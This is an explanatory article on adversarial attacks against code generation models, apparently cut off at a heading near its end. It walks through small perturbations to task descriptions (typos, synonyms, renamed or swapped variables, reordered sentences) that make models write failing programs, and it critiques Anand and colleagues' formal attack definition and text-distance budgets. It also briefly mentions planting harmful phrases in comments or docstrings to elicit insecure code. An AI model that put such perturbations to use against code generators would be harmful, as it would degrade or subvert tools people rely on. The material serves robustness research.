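# Adversarial Attacks on Code Generation Models Through Small Changes to the Task Description

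## Code generators, unit tests and adversarial examples

A code generation model is a language model that writes a program from a description of a programming task in ordinary language. Researchers judge such models by running the programs against tests. An adversarial attack on the task description makes a small change to it, within a limit fixed in advance, that causes a model that had solved the task to write a program that fails the tests. The change, called a perturbation, may be one mistyped letter or a rewritten sentence. The more often a model still writes correct programs after such changes, the more robust it is. Researchers took the idea of adversarial attacks from image recognition, where the size of a change is easy to state as a number.

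### How a model writes a program

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a bracket or a run of spaces. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the end, and the model then computes new probabilities for the longer text. Anand, Kayal and Singh (2021), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Synthetic Code Generation*, built a generator with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the description into an internal representation, and the decoder uses this and the tokens it has already written to write the program one token at a time. Many larger models have no separate encoder and continue the text of the description with code.

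No rule in this loop forces the result to be a valid program. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) point out in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* that such models learn a programming language's grammar from examples, so nobody has to code it by hand. The temperature setting controls how far the sampling strays from the most probable token. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same description should give the same program each time. At higher temperatures, the programs vary from run to run.

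A misspelt word usually breaks into different tokens from the correct word, and the probability of every later token depends on them. Often the shift is too small to matter. But where two candidate tokens have nearly equal probability, a small shift can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the program then builds on that choice. The resulting error can be a single wrong operator. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the task is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different. From the original description, the model InCoder-6B correctly wrote `len(set(data)) == len(data)`. Wang, Li and colleagues then translated the description into another language and back, which changed the wording to "to see if all numbers differ from each other". Given this version, the model wrote `!=` in place of `==`, so its code returned the opposite answer on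 every list. The new wording is, if anything, clearer than the old, and the three worked examples beneath it had not changed.

### Unit tests and benchmarks

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs a function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. One task in the collection of Austin and colleagues is to write a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. In its three tests, the expected result is false for `check(70)` and `check(23)` and true for `check(73)` (73 reversed is 37, and 2 × 37 − 1 = 73). A program solves the task if it passes all three.

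That collection is called Mostly Basic Programming Problems, or MBPP. It holds 974 short Python tasks written by paid contributors, each with a description that is usually one sentence long, a reference solution and three tests. The contributors were told to write descriptions that a person could turn into code without asking questions, but Austin and colleagues found some ambiguous, such as "Write a python function to count the number of squares in a rectangle". They edited and checked 426 of the tasks by hand. On 100 tasks that appear in both versions, their model's success rate rose from 63% to 79%. The editing also repaired odd function signatures and mismatched tests, so the gain did not come from better wording alone, but a benchmark's original descriptions are still not a neutral baseline for measuring the effect of later changes.

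*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the other standard collection, HumanEval, to measure OpenAI's Codex models. It has 164 tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. Its descriptions are docstrings, the explanatory comments at the top of a Python function, and many include examples of input and output. Chen and colleagues wrote every task by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing exercises. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) still tests robustness on both collections, though they date from 2021. Easy tasks are not a problem here, because an attack can only break a task that the model already solves. The examples in the prompts matter more, because if an attack rewrites the sentence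 and leaves them alone, the model can still use them to work out what the program should do.

Tests replaced an older method that scored a program by its textual resemblance to a reference solution. Resemblance is a poor guide to correctness because very different programs can compute the same thing, and a small change, such as `==` to `!=` above, can reverse a program's result. Chen and colleagues compared correct and incorrect Codex programs by BLEU, a resemblance score borrowed from machine translation, and found that the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. Running the program avoids this problem, but a test checks only the inputs it contains, and generated code may do harm when it runs. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the code in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer and the network.

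### The pass@k score

Since sampling is random, one program per task gives a noisy score. Researchers therefore generate several and estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues generate *n* programs for a task, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the number *c* that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\,1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right].$$

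The lower binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from all *n*, and the upper one is the number of those choices in which every program fails. Their ratio is the chance of drawing no correct program. 𝔼 stands for the average over all tasks.

Suppose a model writes five programs for one task and two of them pass. Three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Similarly, pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the plain success rate. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@2 directly from the success rate, here as 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, is biased and gives too low a result on average. They used 200 programs per task for their estimates. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per task and 70.2% with 100.

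A failure after a change of wording may be due to chance. For example, one HumanEval task asks for the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list. A single program from the largest Codex model passed this task's tests with probability 0.17, so the model fails about five times in six even without an attack. Measuring an attack therefore requires either temperature 0 or repeated samples from both the original and the changed descriptions.

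A large *k* can hide a real weakness. If a perturbation cuts each program's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1, pass@1 falls from 50% to 10%, a drop that a user who takes the first program would notice at once, but pass@100 stays above 99.9%.

### Adversarial examples in images

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, the brightness values of the pixels, and returns a label such as "car". Attacks on simpler classifiers are older: NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found them in deep image classifiers. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they searched for the smallest change *r* that makes the classifier *f* return that label:

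$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps all *m* pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A change found by search does far more harm than a random change of the same size. On small images of handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

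The notation ‖*r*‖ stands for a norm, which measures the size of a list of changes as a single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the common choices. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, however many pixels change. A grey image of three pixels with values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) is enough to show the difference.

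| Changed image | Change in each pixel | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.53, 0.20, 0.76) | 0.03, 0, −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.050 |
| (0.54, 0.24, 0.84) | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.069 |
| (0.55, 0.20, 0.80) | 0.05, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

A norm-bounded adversarial example is an image within the chosen limit that the classifier gets wrong. An L-infinity limit of 0.04 allows the images in the top two rows but not the bottom row, while an L2 limit of 0.05 allows those in the top and bottom rows but not the middle row. A classifier can therefore be robust under one norm and fragile under another. Carlini and Wagner add that no norm matches human perception perfectly.

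Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why changes too small to see can have a large effect. A unit in the network might multiply each of *n* pixel values by a weight and add up the results. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the sum grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is here the average size of a weight. The L-infinity size of the change is still only ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, so the total can be large. Random changes push the sum in both directions and mostly cancel, which fits what Szegedy and colleagues had seen with noise. In one example, an ε of 0.007, equal to the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

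Years of work on defences have reduced the weakness without removing it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 image classifiers trained to resist attack. The most robust one for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, labels 93.6% of the original images correctly and 75.28% under attack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of Swin-L, a robust classifier, drops from 79.7% to 62.3% on the larger photographs of ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. Within each benchmark, all classifiers are tested with the same limit and the same standard set of attacks, so they can be ranked.

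### From pixels and labels to sentences and programs

A task description is discrete, unlike an image. A pixel's value can change by 0.001, but no text lies a thousandth of the way from "sum" to "product". NIST notes that image attacks can directly apply gradients, which show which way to adjust each number, and that text attacks cannot simply copy them. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) calls the space of descriptions "discrete and sparse", meaning that there are only finitely many other descriptions within any fixed distance of a given one.

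A finite set of possible changes can still be very large. One MBPP description, which asks for all words of at least 4 characters in a string, contains 78 letters. Replacing one letter with another gives 78 × 25 = 1,950 variants. Replacing two gives nearly 1.9 million, and testing each variant takes at least one run of the model.

Preserving meaning is the harder problem. A photograph of a car still shows a car after an invisible change, but a small edit to a task description can change the task. Replacing "Write" with "Wrihe" and replacing 4 with 5 in that same description each alter one character, but only the second changes which program is required. Anand and colleagues adapted the bounded attack to descriptions by limiting the distance between the original and edited text to δ, the perturbation budget, but a limit on distance alone cannot distinguish these two edits.

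The output differs as well. Judging most generated text is a matter of opinion, as Wang and colleagues observe, but a computer can check a program by running tests on it. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes a correct label, but changing a generated program isn't enough. A reworded description may lead a model to rename a variable or replace a loop with a library call, and the attack succeeds only if the new program gives a wrong result.

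### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its internal values, and can compute which changes would do the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. Liu and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who reaches the code generator through its public interface and cannot make millions of queries.

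White-box attacks, which use full access to the model, are less realistic, but they help researchers avoid overestimating a defence. A failed attack may only show that the attack was weak. For example, defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks on image classifiers from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then used full access to design new attacks that succeeded every time.

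Secrecy doesn't fully protect a model either, because attackers can prepare a change on a model they own and try it on another. Szegedy and colleagues altered images to fool one digit classifier, then tested them on a smaller one, which mislabelled 20.3% of them. The smaller classifier made no errors on images altered with larger random noise.

### Hostile authors and ordinary users

Most people who describe a program want it to work, but the text that reaches a code generator often includes words by other people. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, point to comments, docstrings and bug reports as places where an outsider could plant a harmful phrase. Their own attacks aim to produce insecure programs, which may still pass every functional test, rather than programs that fail. Ordinary users also introduce changes when they mistype, choose a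 synonym or write in a second language. Paul and colleagues use "adversarial robustness" for resistance to deliberate attacks and "operational robustness" for stability under natural variation.

The same measurements serve for both deliberate attacks and ordinary mistakes, because the model receives only the text. "Leasy" for "least" produces the same tokens whether a saboteur or a tired programmer typed it. In either case the experimenter changes the description, runs the model and tests the program, but the changes are chosen differently. For an attacker, the relevant figure is the worst result that a search can find within the budget. For ordinary users, it is the failure rate over the changes people really make, weighted by how often they make them. Such figures can differ widely. In the digit experiment, accuracy was 0% with searched changes and 51% with much larger random ones. A searched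 figure would therefore badly overstate the risk to an everyday user, and a failure rate from random typos is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

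## The formal definition of a bounded attack and its first experiment

In 2021 Anand and colleagues wrote the bounded attack on a task description as a formula and tried five kinds of change on systems that write short programs in a Lisp-like language. Paul and colleagues call this "perhaps" the earliest work on the adversarial robustness of code generation. *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, a closely related paper from February of the same year, tested systems that translate a sentence into a formal expression, such as a database query. It used crowdworkers to filter out changed sentences that no longer had the original meaning.

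### The formula

Anand and colleagues call a changed description NL′ adversarial if the model writes a program *P*<sub>adv</sub> from it such that

$$P_{adv}(e_{j(k,in)})\neq e_{j(k,out)}\quad\text{for all } 1\le j\le n,\; 1\le k\le l,\qquad\text{where } \|NL'-NL\|\le\delta.$$

NL is the original natural-language description. Each of the *n* tasks has *l* tests, and *e* stands for a test: *e*<sub>j(k,in)</sub> is the input of test *k* for task *j*, and *e*<sub>j(k,out)</sub> is the expected output. If the third test of task 7 asks for the length of the string "house", then *e*<sub>7(3,in)</sub> is "house" and *e*<sub>7(3,out)</sub> is 5. The expression between the double bars is the size of the change, and δ is the perturbation budget.

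The expression only makes sense as a distance between two texts, because sentences cannot be subtracted like pixel values. The formula does not specify which distance to use.

The index *j* mistakenly runs over all *n* tasks, so a single program would have to fail the tests of every task in the collection. An attack concerns one task at a time, so *j* should refer only to that task.

A more serious gap is that the formula sets no condition on the model's output before the change. If the model already writes a very poor program from NL, then NL itself, at distance 0, counts as adversarial even though there was no attack.

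### Failing every test or any test

The words "for all" in the formula also cover the tests, so a program counts as adversarial only if it gives a wrong output on every test. When Anand and colleagues compute accuracy, they use the ordinary rule that a program fails a task if it fails any of the task's ten tests. A program that passes nine of the ten therefore raises the error rate in their results but is not adversarial under their formula.

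This gap affects one of their own examples. The original description asks for the product of all the numbers from 1 to *a*. After they deleted the word "all", the model wrote `(* a 1)`, which returns *a*. The result is wrong for *a* = 5, where it should be 120, but correct for *a* = 1 and *a* = 2, so a single test with either of those inputs would stop this program from satisfying the formula. Only some mistakes, such as the `!=` that InCoder-6B wrote in place of `==`, give the wrong answer for every input.

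Results on the same collection of tasks give an estimate of how often the two rules disagree. In *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained a different model on these tasks, using the original descriptions. On the cleaned test set, 93.48% of the programs passed every test and 94.64% passed at least half. So 6.52% failed at least one test, including 1.16% that still passed at least half. More than a sixth of the failing programs would therefore not count under the "every test" formula. The true share is probably higher, because programs that pass only one or two tests would not count either.

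### Program invariance and program directional attacks

A limit on distance alone cannot separate harmless edits from edits that change the task, so Anand and colleagues also compare the correct programs before and after the edit. They write *P*<sub>orig</sub> for the program that belongs to NL and *P*<sub>adv_sol</sub> for one that solves NL′.

A program invariance attack perturbs the description without changing its meaning, so the original program also solves the changed description. The definition expresses this as *P*<sub>orig</sub> = *P*<sub>adv_sol</sub>, where the equals sign has to mean that the two programs do the same thing, not that their code is identical.

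A program directional attack is a task-changing perturbation, meaning that the changed description calls for a different program (*P*<sub>orig</sub> ≠ *P*<sub>adv_sol</sub>). In the paper's example, the right program for "Given a string a, what is the length of a" is `(strlen a)`. When both mentions of *a* become *b*, the right program becomes `(strlen b)`, but the model still wrote `(strlen a)`, which refers to an input that no longer exists.

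In these attacks, the model wrongly changes a working program in response to a synonym, but fails to change the program when the string is renamed. A measure that only rewards a model for writing the same program every time would count the second mistake as robustness.

A perturbation that changes the task also needs new tests. A model that correctly wrote `(strlen b)` would fail the original tests, because their input is called *a*. Anand and colleagues therefore renamed the variables in the descriptions, test inputs and reference programs, although their formula includes only the original tests.

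The string example is a borderline case because its classification depends on the programming language. Polosukhin and Skidanov (2018), who designed the language used in the example, define a program in *Neural Program Search* as a set of named arguments together with a tree of operations, so changing an argument's name makes a new program. Yet both versions take a string and return its length, and a Python test that passes arguments by position would accept either name. Changing "length" to "first letter", by contrast, would alter the task in any language.

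### The AlgoLisp tasks and the three models

The experiment used AlgoLisp, a collection of about 100,000 tasks. Polosukhin and Skidanov generated them from several dozen homework assignments in basic computer science by replacing parts of an assignment, such as "even" with "prime" or "positive", and by combining assignments at random. For example, combining "find all even elements in an array" with "sort an array" gives the task of returning the even elements in sorted order.

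Bednarek, Piaskowski and Krawiec (2018), in *Ain't Nobody Got Time For Coding*, counted only 281 different words and symbols in these descriptions, which average 38 words and symbols in length. They also found that in about 10% of the test tasks, the reference program failed some of its own tests. Anand and colleagues excluded these tasks when they measured accuracy.

Their main target was SketchAdapt, which Nye, Hewitt and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning to Infer Program Sketches*. In SketchAdapt, a neural network first writes a sketch, which is a program with holes in it. A search procedure then tries ways to fill the holes until the program fits the task's input and output examples. SketchAdapt solved 95.8% of the filtered test tasks, the best published result at the time.

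Anand and colleagues added two generators of their own, both transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Vanilla AutoCoder, which has the standard design, solved 96.8% of the tasks. Gated AutoCoder, which adds a filter that controls which parts of the description influence each piece of the program, solved 96.3%. Both work from the description alone, while SketchAdapt also gets examples, so comparing them with SketchAdapt does not measure only sensitivity to wording.

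### Five kinds of change

Anand and colleagues made about 1,000 changed descriptions from test tasks, divided equally among five classes:

- **Variable change** gives a variable a new name, as in the string example.
- **Variable interchange** swaps the names of variables in a description that has several.
- **Redundancy removal** deletes filler words, such as "all" in "all the numbers".
- **Synonym replacement** replaces one word, as when "what is reverse of elements" becomes "what equals reverse of elements".
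- **Voice conversion** should turn an active sentence into a passive one.

The first two are program directional attacks and the other three are program invariance attacks. All are black-box attacks that involve no search. The researchers changed the descriptions using rules and standard language tools without checking how any model responded, so the test included every changed description, whether or not it made a model fail. As a result, most of the "adversarial" descriptions in some classes are not adversarial under the formula. For example, SketchAdapt solved more than 95% of the descriptions whose filler words had been removed.

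The table gives each model's error rate, then three average distances between the changed descriptions and their originals. The error rates in the top row follow from the accuracies on unchanged descriptions.

| Change | SketchAdapt error | Vanilla AutoCoder error | Gated AutoCoder error | Edit distance | Edit distance ÷ length | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 3.2% | 3.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
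| Redundancy removal | 4.7% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 4.55 | 0.13 | 0.044 |
| Synonym replacement | 5.7% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.013 |
| Voice conversion | 70.2% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 16.54 | 0.54 | 0.015 |
| Variable change | 48.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 2.24 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Variable interchange | 70.0% | 67.7% | 67.2% | 4.2 | 0.08 | 0.043 |

Removing filler words had almost no effect. SketchAdapt's error rose by half a percentage point, about one extra failure among 200 descriptions, and Gated AutoCoder did slightly better than before. With synonyms, SketchAdapt failed on about three more descriptions, a difference that chance alone would often produce in a sample this size. Synonyms probably did make the two AutoCoders less accurate, since they failed on about 16 descriptions where six or seven failures would be normal.

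These comparisons are rough because the top row covers the whole filtered test set. A fair baseline would be the error on the original descriptions of the same 200 tasks. Variable interchange, for example, only works on descriptions with at least two variables, and such tasks may be harder even before the change. That could explain a difference of one or two points, but hardly a jump from 4% to 70%.

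### Why two classes did so much damage

Voice conversion raised SketchAdapt's error to 70.2%. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the training data, whose sentences are generally active. Their example, however, contains no passive and changes only the order of the clauses. "Given a number a, your task is to compute a factorial" becomes "Your task is to compute a factorial, given a number a". SketchAdapt then produced `(filter a (partial1 b >))`, which treats the number *a* as a list and uses a variable *b* that is not in the description. If this example is typical, the 70.2% reflects unfamiliar sentence order more than the passive voice. *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* similarly found that its parsers were more robust to changes to single words than to changes to whole sentences.

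Swapping variable names made all three models fail in about two thirds of cases or more. The models generally wrote code as if the names had stayed the same. AlgoLisp uses only a few variable names, and they appear in alphabetical order. A model can therefore do well in training by learning that the second variable is always *b*, without connecting the name in the program to the name in the description.

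The example of a swap shows why the missing condition on the original description matters. The task is to take the part of the array *a* from position *b* to position *c* × *d*, and the correct program is `(slice a b (* c d))`. For the original description, Anand and colleagues list `(slice a d (* c b))`, which is already wrong. They list the same program for the changed description. Either the table has a misprint or the model failed before the attack.

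These failures depend heavily on how a system prepares its input. Bednarek and colleagues' generator replaces variable names with placeholders, and the first new variable in every description gets the same placeholder. A consistent renaming should therefore leave the network's input unchanged, so neither of the two variable attacks could work. Anand and colleagues did not test this system because they could not get its code or a trained model.

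How robust a model appears on average also depends on which classes of attack are included. SketchAdapt's average error is 39.7% over all five classes. Over redundancy removal and synonym replacement alone, it is 5.2%, close to its error without any attack.

The numbers are now mainly of historical interest because the three models were trained on AlgoLisp, which has a vocabulary of 281 words, while current code generators are trained on far more varied English. Anand and colleagues attributed the errors to the narrow training data and enlarged it to reduce them.

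### Distances without a budget

The edit distances in the table appear to count words, although Anand and colleagues do not name the unit. Replacing "is" with "equals" takes five character edits but one word edit, and the average distance for synonyms is exactly 1. Anand and colleagues also give the average description length as 37.97 characters, while Bednarek and colleagues count 38 tokens. Reading the distances as characters would make the changes seem far smaller than they were.

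The experiment never sets a value for δ. The researchers made the changes first and measured their size afterwards. They limited only synonym replacement, to one word per description, because further replacements led to bad grammar and to words outside the models' vocabulary. Paul and colleagues add that the experiment did not try to find the smallest harmful change. Without a δ, the condition ‖NL′ − NL‖ ≤ δ excludes nothing, and the error rates come from attacks of very different sizes. A voice conversion alters more than half of a description, while a synonym alters about 3% of it.

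A fixed budget would have changed the results, and the choice of distance would have mattered as much as the size of the budget. Judging by the class averages, a limit of five words allows every class except voice conversion, and Vanilla AutoCoder's worst error is then 67.7%, from swapped variables. A limit of 0.02 on embedding distance allows voice conversion, synonyms and renamed variables but excludes the swaps, and the model's worst error falls to 42.5%. The averages don't show the spread within each class, so the actual error rates under either limit are unknown.

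Neither distance predicts how much harm a change does. Removing filler has the largest embedding distance in the table but hardly affected any model, while renaming a variable has the smallest and broke more than 40% of the programs.

### What the two students rated

Anand and colleagues also asked two undergraduates with programming experience to rate ten changed descriptions from each class, together with their originals. The students scored each description from 1 to 5 for grammar and for naturalness, meaning whether it could have come from AlgoLisp itself. The average grammar score fell from 4.10 for the originals to 3.73 for the changed descriptions, and the average naturalness score fell from 3.94 to 3.71.

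The changes the students noticed were different from the ones that broke the programs. Removing filler words lowered the grammar score most, from 4.20 to 3.60, but had almost no effect on the models. Renaming variables left the grammar score almost unchanged, going from 4.20 to 4.25, and swapping them raised the naturalness score slightly, from 3.45 to 3.60.

The researchers used these scores to compute a "confusion" percentage, meant to show how hard it was to tell changed descriptions from originals. They divided the difference between the two average scores by 5 and subtracted the result from 1, which gave 92.4% for grammar and 94.4% for naturalness. This formula makes the attack look better than it should, because scores from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4. Even if every original scored 5 and every changed description scored 1, the result would be 20%, and a drop of a full point still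 gives 80%. The students also never tried to pick out the changed text.

More importantly, the rating does not cover whether the changed description still specifies the same program. A sentence can be grammatical and natural but describe a different task. For redundancy removal, the researchers used a tool that deleted common words at random. If it ever deleted a "not", the model would be right to write a different program.

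### A corrected definition

A usable definition has to repair these faults. Let *x* be the original description and *x*′ the changed one. *M*(*x*) is the program that model *M* writes from *x*, *d* is a stated distance between texts, and *S*(*x*) is the set of all programs that are correct for *x*. The task has *l* tests, with inputs *u*<sub>k</sub> and expected outputs *v*<sub>k</sub>. Then *x*′ is a successful attack on *M* within the budget δ if

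$$\begin{aligned}
&d(x,x')\le\delta && \text{(the change is small enough)}\\
&S(x')=S(x) && \text{(the same programs are correct)}\\
&M(x)(u_k)=v_k\ \text{ for every } k && \text{(the model solved the original)}\\
&M(x')(u_k)\neq v_k\ \text{ for at least one } k && \text{(it fails after the change)}
\end{aligned}$$

The condition *S*(*x*′) = *S*(*x*) is a little stricter than program invariance, which only requires that the original program still solve the changed description. Suppose a task asks for the even numbers in a list in sorted order, and the change deletes "in sorted order". The original program is still correct, but a program that leaves the numbers unsorted is now correct too, and the old tests would wrongly reject it. Under the stricter condition, the old tests remain valid for every program.

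Other work supports parts of this definition. *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model* (2023), a study of Codex, counts a changed sentence as adversarial only if people judge that its meaning is the same and the model's output is wrong. Paul and colleagues count a failure if even one test gives a different result, but they compare the new program's results with those of the program the model wrote from the original description, not with expected outputs.

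If a model samples its programs at random, the last two conditions apply to its probability of passing before and after the change. The definition excludes perturbations that change the task, because for them *S*(*x*′) differs from *S*(*x*). Those perturbations check whether a model follows a change in the task, and they need their own tests and score.

In the example of the deleted "all", the distance is 1 if *d* counts words, so any budget of at least one word allows the change. The deletion doesn't change the task, which is still to compute the product of the numbers from 1 to *a*. The model wrote a correct recursive program from the original description but wrote `(* a 1)` from the changed one. A test with *a* = 5 is enough to make this a successful attack, even if the wrong program passes another test with *a* = 2.

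## Measuring how far a description has been changed

A perturbation budget needs a rule that assigns a number to any pair of texts. Such a rule is a metric if it meets three conditions, which Fisman, Grogin and colleagues (2022) set out in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric*. The distance is zero only between identical texts, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two texts is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. This last condition, the triangle inequality, matters when an attack proceeds in steps, because it ensures that two steps of at most δ/2 each stay within a budget of δ. Several popular measures of text distance fail at least one condition.

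The shortened MBPP description "find all words which are at least 4 characters long" shows how the measures differ. It has 10 words and 51 characters, counting spaces. The table gives four changed versions. BLEU measures similarity, so a higher score means a smaller change.

| Changed description | Character edits | Edits ÷ longer length | Word edits | BLEU | Same task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
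| find all **wprds** which are at **leasy** 4 **charavters** long | 3 | 0.059 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| find all words which are at **most** 4 characters long | 3 | 0.059 | 1 | 0.66 | No |
| find all words which are at least **5** characters long | 1 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.71 | No |
| find all words **with 4 or more characters** | 19 | 0.37 | 6 | 0 | Yes |

In every column, a limit loose enough to allow the three typos also allows both changes of task. The faithful rewording requires a much looser limit than the typos do, at least when the change is measured in edits.

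### Counting edits

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, define edit distance by working through both texts from the front:

$$
d(a,b)=\begin{cases}
|a| & \text{if } b \text{ is empty}\\
|b| & \text{if } a \text{ is empty}\\
d(a_{2:},b_{2:}) & \text{if } a_1=b_1\\
1+\min\{\,d(a_{2:},b),\;d(a,b_{2:}),\;d(a_{2:},b_{2:})\,\} & \text{otherwise}
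\end{cases}
$$

Here |*a*| is the length of *a*, *a*<sub>1</sub> is its first character and *a*<sub>2:</sub> is the rest. If the first characters of *a* and *b* match, the formula skips them without adding an edit. Otherwise it adds one edit and uses whichever of three options gives the fewest edits in total: deleting the first character of *a*, inserting the first character of *b*, or replacing the first character of *a* with that of *b*. Changing "least" to "most" takes three edits, because *l* becomes *m*, *e* becomes *o*, *a* is deleted and "st" stays the same.

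Edit distance is a metric, and computing it doesn't require a language model. Attacks on single characters commonly set a low limit on it to keep changes hard to notice. But it doesn't account for what the characters mean, and it doesn't always match how people make mistakes. Typing "wrods" for "words" is a single slip, but it counts as two edits because the standard distance has no operation for swapping neighbouring characters.

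The same formula works with words in place of characters, and the result is again a metric. A word with one wrong letter counts as a different word, so the three typos count as much as three replaced words, while changing "least" to "most" counts as only one edit.

With insertions, deletions and every keyboard character included, even a tiny budget covers many more texts than letter replacements alone. Pi and Zhang (2025), in *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls*, give exact counts for two kinds of edit. For a text of *n* characters and an alphabet of *q* symbols, the number of different texts is

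$$
\sum_{i=0}^{p}\binom{n}{i}(q-1)^i \;\text{ with at most } p \text{ substitutions},\qquad
\sum_{i=0}^{t}\binom{n+t}{i}(q-1)^i \;\text{ with exactly } t \text{ insertions}.
$$

An ordinary English keyboard has 95 characters, including the space. For a text of 100 characters, one substitution can produce 9,400 new texts, one insertion 9,495 and one deletion at most 100, so about 19,000 texts are one edit away.

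Roughly 180 million variants are within two edits of the description. About 89 million of them combine an insertion with a substitution, 46 million have two insertions and 44 million have two substitutions. The rest involve a deletion. Testing them all would take almost six years at one model run per second.

Proving that a model withstands all these changes without testing each one is also hard. For images, a common method is to draw a box around all the allowed inputs and show that the output stays correct everywhere inside it. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain that this fails for text because, if any character may change at any position, the box contains every sentence of the same length, and insertions and deletions change the length. Their method works for small text classifiers. On a collection of news articles,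 it guaranteed a correct label for 38.80% of the texts at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2.

### Short and long descriptions

A fixed δ allows a proportionally larger change to a short description than to a long one. Five character edits can alter about one character in ten of the 51-character description, but only one in 200 of a 1,000-character docstring, which then looks almost untouched. But the attacker has about twenty times as many places to make each edit in the longer text, so the same δ isn't necessarily stricter for long descriptions.

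The usual correction divides by length. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) uses the longer of the two texts and turns the result into a similarity score:

$$
\text{similarity}(a,b)=1-\frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}.
$$

The fraction itself is the distance in the table's third column. It is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. The strings "ab" and "aba" are one edit apart, as are "aba" and "ba", so each of these distances is 1/3. But turning "ab" into "ba" takes two edits in strings of length 2, which gives a distance of 1, more than the total of 2/3 for going through "aba".

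Fisman and colleagues prove that dividing the number of edits by the length of the whole editing sequence, including the characters it leaves unchanged, solves this problem. The distance is the lowest ratio that any sequence gives. From "ab" to "ba", the best sequence deletes "a", keeps "b" and inserts "a", which is two edits in three steps. The distance is therefore 2/3, the same as for the detour. The formula 2*d* ÷ (|*a*| + |*b*| + *d*) also gives a metric, where *d* is the ordinary edit distance and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the two strings.

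The choice between these versions matters little for most robustness tests. The simple ratio rarely breaks the triangle inequality when the texts have similar lengths (*Non-Metric Space Library Manual*, 2015), and a small perturbation hardly changes the length.

A more serious problem is that dividing the number of edits by the description's length makes edit density comparable across descriptions, but not the damage the edits can do. A budget of 2% permits one edit in the 51-character description, enough to replace 4 with 5, while a budget of 1% permits none. In a description of 1,000 characters, 2% permits 20 edits, enough to change "at least" to "at most" in six places.

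Many studies count replaced words instead. If the words of the original are *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>n</sub> and those of the changed version are *w*′<sub>1</sub> to *w*′<sub>n</sub>, the share replaced is

$$
\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : w_i\neq w'_i\,\}\bigr|.
$$

The number of replaced words is easy to control, because an attack can stop after a set number of replacements. Among descriptions with the same number of words, both the number and the share of replaced words are metrics in the mathematical sense. Neither applies to insertions, deletions or most rewordings, which leave no word-for-word match. In the tests of Paul and colleagues, the shortest description has 11 words and the longest has 35, so replacing one word changes 9% of the shortest and 3% of the longest.

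The count also does not measure how far each new word is from the old one. Paul and colleagues therefore record the rank of each substitute among the words nearest to the original in a table of word vectors. In that table, "protagonist" is the second-nearest word to "character", a substitution that makes sense in a novel but not in a task about strings.

### One character, several tokens

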